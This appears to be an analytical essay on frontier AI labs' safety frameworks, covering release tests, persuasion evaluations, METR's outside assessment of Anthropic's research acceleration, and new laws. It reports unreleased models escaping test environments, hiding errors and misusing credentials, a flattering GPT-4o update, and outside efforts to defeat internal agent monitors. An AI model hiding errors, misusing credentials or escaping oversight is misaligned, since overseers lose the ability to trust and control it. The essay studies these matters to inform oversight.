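The best evidence for monitoring comes from comparing OpenAI's two incidents. In July, an unmonitored model took part in an attack on another company. In September, monitors noticed a much smaller breach within minutes. The September model may have been less persistent, so the comparison doesn't prove that monitoring made the difference. But early detection gave staff a chance to intervene, which they didn't have in July, and that seems to justify using 20% more computing.

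In September, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which unreleased models had misbehaved during training or testing, for example by hiding errors or misusing credentials, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. There may have been many more incidents, as California's lawsuit against the company, filed in November, alleges at least 80 escapes from testing environments.

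A company deciding on its own will tend to spend too little on managing these risks, because it pays for every day of delay while much of the damage from an escape falls on outsiders like Hugging Face, which had no say in the test. A company that pauses alone also loses ground to its rivals. Amodei wants a federal law requiring every developer to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants companies to be required to notify an organisation promptly if, during development or testing, a model gets past that organisation's security controls without permission and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential data.

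## Handling harms that the levels leave out

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no safety levels for fraud, damage to users' mental health or harm to children. Anthropic and OpenAI have none for election interference either, and at Google DeepMind it could count only as a form of manipulation. The companies handle these harms through a separate process with its own rules and tests, so a parent or a bank can learn almost nothing about them from a model's safety level.

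### The rules that apply instead

Each company has a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with its models. OpenAI, for example, prohibits political campaigning and lobbying. Each company trains its models to refuse requests that break its policy, then tests how often the models refuse them. For its own apps, it writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Filters and monitoring catch some of the violations that these measures miss, and staff can investigate and close accounts.

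Users in distress need a different response, because talking about suicide doesn't break a rule and a bare refusal could make things worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes wider access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and a system that moves sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI already tested how its models handled suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it announced that it would also routinely test how they handle other mental health emergencies and emotional reliance on AI.

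### Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1

Before releasing Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic tested it with single harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its usage policy. It also ran longer conversations in which another Claude model played the user, following aims and tactics that Anthropic's staff had specified. Fable 5.1 passed a conversation only if it behaved appropriately throughout. Anthropic ran most tests twice, once on the model alone and once with the system prompt for claude.ai, its consumer site.

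| Share of acceptable responses or conversations | Fable 5, bare | Fable 5, claude.ai | Fable 5.1, bare | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all areas | 96.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Long conversations: suicide and self-harm | 58% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Long conversations: child safety | 88% | 98% | 84% | 100% |
| Long conversations: elections | 88% | 93% | 90% | 88% |

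The results for long conversations are imprecise. The bare model's 60% on suicide and self-harm has a margin of error of ±14 percentage points, so the differences between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in these results mean little. The gap between the bare model's 60% and the 94% on claude.ai is too large to dismiss as imprecision.

Anthropic's reviewers found that the bare model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping, though always in answers that discouraged it and directed the user to other people for help. Shortly before the launch, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction not to describe self-harm as effective. This partly fixed the problem on claude.ai.

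The instruction doesn't protect people who use the same model elsewhere. A company that builds a companionship app on Fable 5.1 writes its own system prompt, and Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards. Anthropic's other production safeguards also reduce some of the failures, so the app's users would probably fare better than the bare model's scores suggest. How much better depends partly on the safeguards the developer adds, and the developer may not have read the system card.

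In child safety tests, the model refused almost every openly harmful request. In some long conversations, however, it accepted an academic or protective reason and gave specific details about how abusers groom children. Anthropic judged that this would not meaningfully help an offender, because literature on protecting children already contains the same details. In one election test, the model kept refusing to build a list of invented supporters, but while refusing it described how someone could build one.

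### OpenAI's tests of Astra

OpenAI based its main tests for GPT-6 Astra on the kinds of real conversation its existing models had handled badly. The tests are deliberately hard, so their error rates don't show how often ordinary users get a bad answer. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, even without the filters and other safeguards that come with the finished product.

In some test conversations about self-harm and violence, no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange. Astra improved on all of these tests when OpenAI reran them with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

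OpenAI has stricter rules for users under 18, including a ban on romantic roleplay. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six test categories for this group, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. But OpenAI ran these tests with the under-18 protections switched on. Those protections apply only to users known or predicted to be minors, so the scores don't cover minors mistaken for adults.

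Tests before a launch can't show how often a problem affects real users. OpenAI's November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1 therefore reported early measurements from live use alongside results from near-worst-case test conversations. Live measurements can reveal a change in how people use a model, but only after users have encountered the problem.

### Whether a bad result can stop a release

Neither company states a minimum score that a model must reach on these tests to be released. OpenAI says it tests the model without outside safeguards to ensure that its behaviour "meets our safety bar". That implies a minimum, but outsiders can't tell what it is.

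Anthropic has released models with known weaknesses. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported some regressions in how the model responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It said that system prompt updates had largely dealt with these problems and that it was working to address them in training future models. Three months later, the model's score on long conversations about suicide, tested without a system prompt, had barely changed, so any improvement from training was too small for the test to detect.

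*CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for reporting such regressions with little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic did mention them in the opening summary, shortly after stating that the models performed similarly to earlier ones, so the complaint is about emphasis rather than concealment. Simula notes comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and regards the pattern as common to the leading developers.

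OpenAI has had to withdraw a model because of a harm that its safety levels did not cover. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and reinforce their doubts and anger. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no specific test for this behaviour before launch. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other results were good and users in a trial liked it. OpenAI began removing the update within days and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch in future.

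A bad result can therefore stop a release at OpenAI, at least on paper. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, because companies publish system cards for the models they release but rarely describe the versions they retrained or abandoned. Unlike with a safety level, outsiders also don't know in advance which result would stop a launch.

### How hacking became severe

The division between present-day and catastrophic harms works only if someone notices when a harm moves from one group to the other. Hacking moved from present-day to catastrophic in about two years. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for cybersecurity, and two months later Anthropic argued that computer use added little to what existing attack tools could do. By September 2026, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI had rated Astra Critical.

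OpenAI was better prepared for this change than Anthropic because it had tracked cybersecurity since 2023. Companies likewise need to measure other familiar harms while they are still minor.

Ordinary safety tests are badly suited to measuring how much damage a model could do through fraud and abuse. In a weapons test, the company removes the model's refusals to find out what it can do, but in most fraud and abuse tests it checks whether the finished model refuses. For example, Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful computer tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of them and Opus 5 refused 93.8%. This suggests that Mythos 5.1 was more willing to help, but it doesn't show how much damage either model could have done on the tasks it accepted. A new model might be able to run thousands of convincing scams at once and still have the same refusal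 rate as its predecessor.

### Harms that add up

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, after Florida did so in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

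These allegations have not been proven in court. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Astra's better test scores neither prove nor disprove the allegations, since people had been using earlier models for years.

Even if all the allegations were true, these injuries mostly happen to one person at a time, so no single incident would come near OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The total could still be large because so many people use ChatGPT. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It was then reporting 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would be in distress whatever ChatGPT did, and it may help some of them. But if it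 gave a seriously harmful answer to only one in a thousand of them, that would affect about 1,200 people a week.

Tests of a few hundred prompts can't rule out failures that rare. Opus 5, for instance, declined all 300 harmful prompts in Anthropic's single-request election test. Even if those prompts were a random sample of real requests, the true failure rate could still be up to about 1%.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't clearly exclude harms that build up in this way, because the deaths or injuries need not happen in one incident. The rule that a tracked harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy is a greater obstacle to including them. A company that monitors its users can notice injuries increasing and change the product before the total becomes enormous. This is a good reason not to set a threshold if the company does notice and act. If the states' allegations are true,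 OpenAI did not do enough.

Many small frauds can also add up to large losses. Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024, mostly from fraud. If AI doubled that figure, the increase would still fall far short of the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in the Preparedness Framework.

### Slow effects on institutions

Some possible harms have no identifiable victim or incident. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, problems such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption make one another worse and gradually weaken a society, until a shock that a stronger society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. On this view, some present-day harms are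 early stages of a catastrophe, and a company that sorts harms into two groups will misjudge them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a different route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate. If AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after human interests. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies is less vulnerable to strikes. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

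Both arguments are theoretical, and neither establishes how likely such an outcome is. One objection is that slow changes give people time to respond with laws, elections or new habits. OpenAI relies on a similar idea when it leaves correctable harms off its list. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people's ability to respond also declines, because workers and voters lose their bargaining power as institutions stop needing them. The disagreement is therefore about whether societies would act while they still could.

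Testing one model would not resolve this, because the effect depends on how many organisations adopt AI, which jobs they give it, and whether they can later return to human labour. Anthropic could rate a model correctly on every threat in its policy and learn nothing about these factors. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human influence over the economy, culture and politics directly. That would be a task for governments and researchers more than for a company's testers, although AI companies have much of the data on how organisations use their models.

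### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's original 2023 framework, and the only one in which GPT-4o scored above Low in August 2024. The model's text was more persuasive than human writing in three of 12 comparisons, though not overall, and OpenAI judged its persuasion risk to be marginally Medium.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that the risks don't fit the criteria for a Tracked Category. OpenAI continued to prohibit political manipulation, investigate influence operations and study how its models affect users' emotions. It also supported technical standards and state bills for labelling where digital content comes from.

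The first reason isn't decisive, because cybersecurity also needs society-wide solutions, such as repairing vulnerable software, and OpenAI still tracks it. The second would be easier to assess if OpenAI had explained which criterion persuasion doesn't meet.

Google moved in the opposite direction five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. Flynn and colleagues explained that the threshold put into practice Google's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people, and that Google would keep working on how to measure the risk.

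Both companies reserve their thresholds for severe harm, so they disagree mainly about whether manipulation by AI could plausibly cause it. Later experiments give some support to each position.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are the stronger evidence, since people can easily tell a researcher that they have changed their minds but are less likely to give money unless they mean it.

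Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more secretive method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

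The experiments suggest that AI is very persuasive when people engage with an argument and much less persuasive when it slips the argument into conversations about other things. A hostile government would therefore have to get people to talk to its chatbot about politics, which is harder than generating the messages. Still, a one-point shift could matter in a close election if a widely used assistant influenced all its users in the same direction. The experiment measured opinion on one policy, and people probably hold their choice of party more firmly, so the effect on votes might be even smaller.

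Training and prompting can change how persuasive a model is, which complicates rating it for persuasion. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models less accurate. Someone could therefore train a less capable model to do much of what a company feared from its best one, so holding back the best model would prevent less harm than it would in cybersecurity.

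Legal requirements have meanwhile led the companies to address persuasion again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three have signed, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess. Anthropic's main policy has no row for it, but the company's Frontier Compliance Framework defines two tiers for it. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It can also exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

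To test for this, Anthropic gave a version of Mythos 5.1 with weakened refusals a set of simulated social networks with account bans and posting limits. The model had to run a campaign lasting several weeks, either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame divisions between social groups. At the highest difficulty, its median scores were 29.5 out of 32 in the voting scenario and 28.5 in the other, up from 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5.

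Those scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but it called the result inconclusive and released Fable 5.1. It gave two reasons. The model had scored close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and Claude had simulated the targets. The second reason is strong because, in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, real people's views barely changed when a chatbot covertly tried to influence them.

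Yet Anthropic handled this uncertainty differently from uncertainty about weapons. When it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a weapons threshold in 2025, it added protections as though the model had. With Mythos 5.1, it did not judge the model to have reached Tier 2, because the evidence was inconclusive, though it said it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards. The finished model refused both campaigns, so the immediate danger came only from people who could get around the refusals. An eight-week experiment on real people could reduce the uncertainty, but it would take up most of the time between releases like Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

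### The case for keeping levels narrow

The best argument for a short list of levels is that companies can correct many ordinary harms after release. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and Anthropic can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon. But nobody can recall a pathogen or a stolen copy of a model's weights. It makes sense to demand the most evidence before release for harms that can't be corrected afterward.

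Anthropic needs biologists, chemists and outside testers to decide whether a model has crossed a weapons threshold, and even then it is often unsure. If a poor result on political bias or drug advice set off the same process, the people who run it would have less time to assess weapons risks, and executives might start to treat a crossed threshold as routine. Some harms also lack a clear, measurable point at which a company should act, so setting a threshold for them would add paperwork without helping testers decide when to stop a release.

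Other institutions already deal with much of the harm that the levels leave out. Banks look for fraud, election authorities enforce campaign rules, and consumer protection law applies to chatbots as it does to other products. Courts and regulators can also examine injuries across a whole population, which a test of one model cannot show.

These arguments hold up fairly well against the challenge from hacking if companies review their lists often and measure what models can do as well as what they refuse to do. For example, Google could add a tracked capability level, its lower kind of threshold, for fraud or smaller-scale manipulation.

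The state lawsuits only partly address the problem of accumulating injuries. They show that other institutions can act, and a successful suit could force changes that no voluntary policy would. But a lawsuit usually follows the injury, sometimes by years, and correcting the product later is no remedy for a family that has already lost someone. A company can also release several more models before a court decides.

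The argument that other institutions will cover the harms that safety levels leave out is weakest for slow effects on institutions themselves. A safety level would be the wrong tool for these effects because no company can measure them in a single model, but that doesn't mean anyone else is measuring them.

Companies could close part of the gap without adding any levels. Anthropic and OpenAI already test each major release on suicide and child safety. They could publish a minimum score for each test, apply it to both their own apps and the bare model that outside developers receive, and commit to delaying any model that scores below it.

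## Checking a company's rating from outside

A published minimum score would constrain a company only if outsiders could check the score. Safety levels have the same weakness, because the company that sells a model also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean.

### What an outsider needs

To judge a rating, an outsider needs the wording of the threshold, the evidence about what the model can do, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the reasons for the decision. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish their thresholds, but they publish the other three only in part.

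| What an outsider needs | What the companies publish | What they often keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The full wording | Cutoffs for some tests |
| Evidence about the model | Test scores and expert opinions | Sensitive biology results and measures of research speed |
| Evidence about the safeguards | Descriptions of filters and monitors, with some attack success rates | The failure rate they would accept |
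| Reasons for the decision | System cards and risk reports | Redacted passages and internal criticism |

Even full publication wouldn't reveal what a company has overlooked. In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before its staff noticed. It then raised its risk estimate for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is. A reader of every system card from those months would have had little chance of finding the gap.

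Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the best case to study in detail, because outsiders spent 11 weeks with much of the unpublished evidence and then publicly disagreed with the company.

### Doubling the rate of progress

The part of this threshold that mattered in 2026 was whether Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

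In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the yearly gain becomes 81-fold (9 × 9).

Automated research mainly improves the algorithms. If computing power still only triples, a combined 81-fold gain requires the algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a single year (3 × 27 = 81), which normally takes three years.

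Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extended this reasoning to estimate how much faster the researchers themselves would have to work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its study of Anthropic.

Cotra assumed that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra settled on a speed-up of about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

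Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close to the estimate. But the estimate assumes that AI has doubled progress, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, so the match is weak evidence that the doubling happened.

### The August report and its private version

Anthropic published the Risk Report on 14 August. In it, the company said that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. The company added that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

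METR read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public version. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

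The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it would have led readers to think the company was some distance from the threshold, when its own staff thought it might already be past a factor of two. One more sentence about the uncertainty would have fixed this without revealing secrets.

METR had criticised the previous report more severely. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had cited, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier evidence that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

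The February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied on evidence Anthropic had never published, including the survey, internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. A report can therefore be impossible to check even when nothing in it is redacted.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

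METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

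METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The table converts the estimates into yearly gains, using the policy's example of a 9-fold gain in a normal year. The conversion is only illustrative because the index measures benchmark performance, not computing power or efficiency.

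| Pace compared with before | Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | About 22-fold | METR's estimate with other developers' models included |
| 1.5 times | 27-fold | Lower end of METR's 95% confidence interval |
| 1.9 times | About 65-fold | METR's main estimate |
| 2 times | 81-fold | Anthropic's threshold |
| 2.8 times | About 470-fold | Upper end of METR's 95% confidence interval |

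The threshold lies well inside the confidence interval, so the index can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

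The cause of the acceleration in progress also matters under the policy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

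Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it did so because rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say where it had relied on redacted material. It warned that much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

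Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased internal models make that explanation very hard to sustain. An outsider with every public benchmark score but no access to the company could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion.

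On the same day, METR criticized the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold".

### The release of Fable 5.2 and the statement a day later

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. It told investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

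Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In the system card, it said it did not consider the underlying model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company amended its prospectus again to say it had determined that the threshold had been met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

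*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) argues that both statements can be true, although they look contradictory. The system card covers one model, and the prospectus covers the direction of the company's research. The policy allows for this by including progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. Somebody who read only the system card, the usual place to look for a model's rating, would have missed the more important statement in the prospectus.

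Where Anthropic made the announcement also matters, because investors can sue over a materially false statement in a prospectus, whereas the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Anthropic therefore had a strong legal reason to settle the question, and the wording in the investors' document changed from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in about a week.

### What meeting the threshold required

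Anthropic's policy lists its plans for this threshold, including security research, outside review of its Risk Reports, and an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than the company's bug bounty participants.

These promises are weaker than they appear. The list gives no deadlines, and according to a footnote, it summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and adds no separate plans. Many of the practical goals belong in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the policy describes as "not hard commitments".

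Nothing on it required Anthropic to stop training models, using them for research or selling them, and Fable 5.2 stayed on sale. When Anthropic paused new releases later that month, Amodei attributed the pause to the quality of its misuse classifiers, not to this threshold.

Anthropic's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. In November the company said that its rate of progress had met the threshold but its newest model had not. Read literally, the strongest promises applied to none of its models, even though the company had met the threshold. The promise to delay while in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only with clear evidence that no competitor is close.

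### Two readings of the same threshold

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The results did not surprise Mowshowitz, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same. He was more surprised that METR's own staff had expected little acceleration. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report. He also wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version and whatever else it knows.

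Under Anthropic's interpretation, current models don't yet meet the test, but the company warned early because it expects later models to meet it. This counts in its favour, since a company that wanted to avoid the label could have waited for firmer measurements. Anthropic had also opened its records to METR, and thezvi acknowledged that the August report contained much that the company didn't have to disclose.

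The evidence doesn't show that Cotra is right about the date. METR's main estimate is slightly below two, and "plausible" doesn't mean proven. But under Anthropic's 2025 policy, doubt counted against the company, so METR's finding about the July models would probably have been enough. Under the current policy, the threshold counts as met when Anthropic determines that it has been, which let the company treat an uncertain result as "not yet" for almost three months.

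Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a rapid speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original prospectus as saying that the core business plan was to "close the loop", with AI improving AI, and that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed. A company with that incentive is a poor sole judge of whether AI has started to improve AI in this way.

### Evaluators inside the companies

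METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are an example of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with access to its staff and private data. Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators whatever its competitors do, according to Mowshowitz, while the other main steps it proposes for slowing AI development depend on the whole industry.

METR has worked with Anthropic on very different terms in the space of a few months.

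| METR's work | What it had access to | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Mythos 5.1 before release, September 2026 | The model for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final version |
| Review of the August report on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Could redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither |
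| Study of research acceleration, November 2026 | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data, over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and did so heavily |

The short tests before release are weak evidence on their own. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests of its own. This kind of review is quick and useful, but it is closer to an informed second opinion on the company's data than to an independent test.

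Anthropic's veto over the October review is the most troubling term, even though the company didn't use it. If a company can block an unfavourable review, readers can't know whether the published ones are typical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed the veto in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new approach to independent evaluators.

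Evaluators can also attack a company's safeguards, which produces evidence that the company's own description of them can't. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Updates* reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

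Outside reviewers have so far mostly had deep access to one company at a time, which makes it hard to compare companies. An exception is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no company had made it leave out anything important to its conclusions. This suggests the November redactions were heavy because of the subject, research speed, which is a trade secret in a way that a monitoring failure usually isn't.

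Evaluators need their own funding and good security. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't have to depend on fees from the companies it examines. But it disclosed two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it is an obvious target because it holds several developers' secrets.

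### Outside reviews of risk reports

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Redactions count as significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and Anthropic has commissioned some reviews voluntarily.

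In a full review, outside reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. The company asks them to publish comments within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and whether the redactions were fair. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They can't publish confidential information, but Anthropic promises not to otherwise restrict what they write.

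These are good terms, and clearly better than a veto. But the review can begin as late as a week after the board and the Trust receive the report, and by then Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. A reviewer can embarrass the company or change the next report, but can't delay a release.

The policy also provides for an outside check, roughly once a year, on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That check doesn't cover whether the resulting decisions were right.

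### Government testing

Government testers can know things that private testers can't, such as classified details of weapons. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. Developers also cooperate voluntarily with the UK AI Security Institute, which isn't a regulator. METR partners with the UK institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

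A worrying result from such a test doesn't automatically delay a release. The UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a short test, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

The clearest case of a government stopping a frontier model came after release, when a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government published no safety threshold that developers could have used to plan for the order or that outsiders could have used to judge it.

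### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and the code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a recognised way to meet them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
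|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one, with thresholds and safeguards, and follow it | Similar to California | Set risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, and give the framework to the AI Office |
| At release | Publish a summary of the risk assessment and of outside evaluators' role | Similar to California | Give the AI Office a report on the model, usually with outside evaluation |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
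| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power over a release | None in advance | None in advance | No advance approval, but the European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

SB 53's fullest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers set their own thresholds, so one could choose a very high threshold and still comply, provided it published the threshold and did what it had promised. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from their internal use of models, which gives the state some information about systems the public can't use.

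Under the law, the state's attorney general can seek fines if a large developer breaks its own published framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the attorney general may be unable to enforce most of its more ambitious voluntary goals.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule might not have changed Anthropic's August report, since "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate.

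New York's legislature passed a bill with a stronger rule in June 2025. The bill would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped the ban when they brought the law closer to California's.

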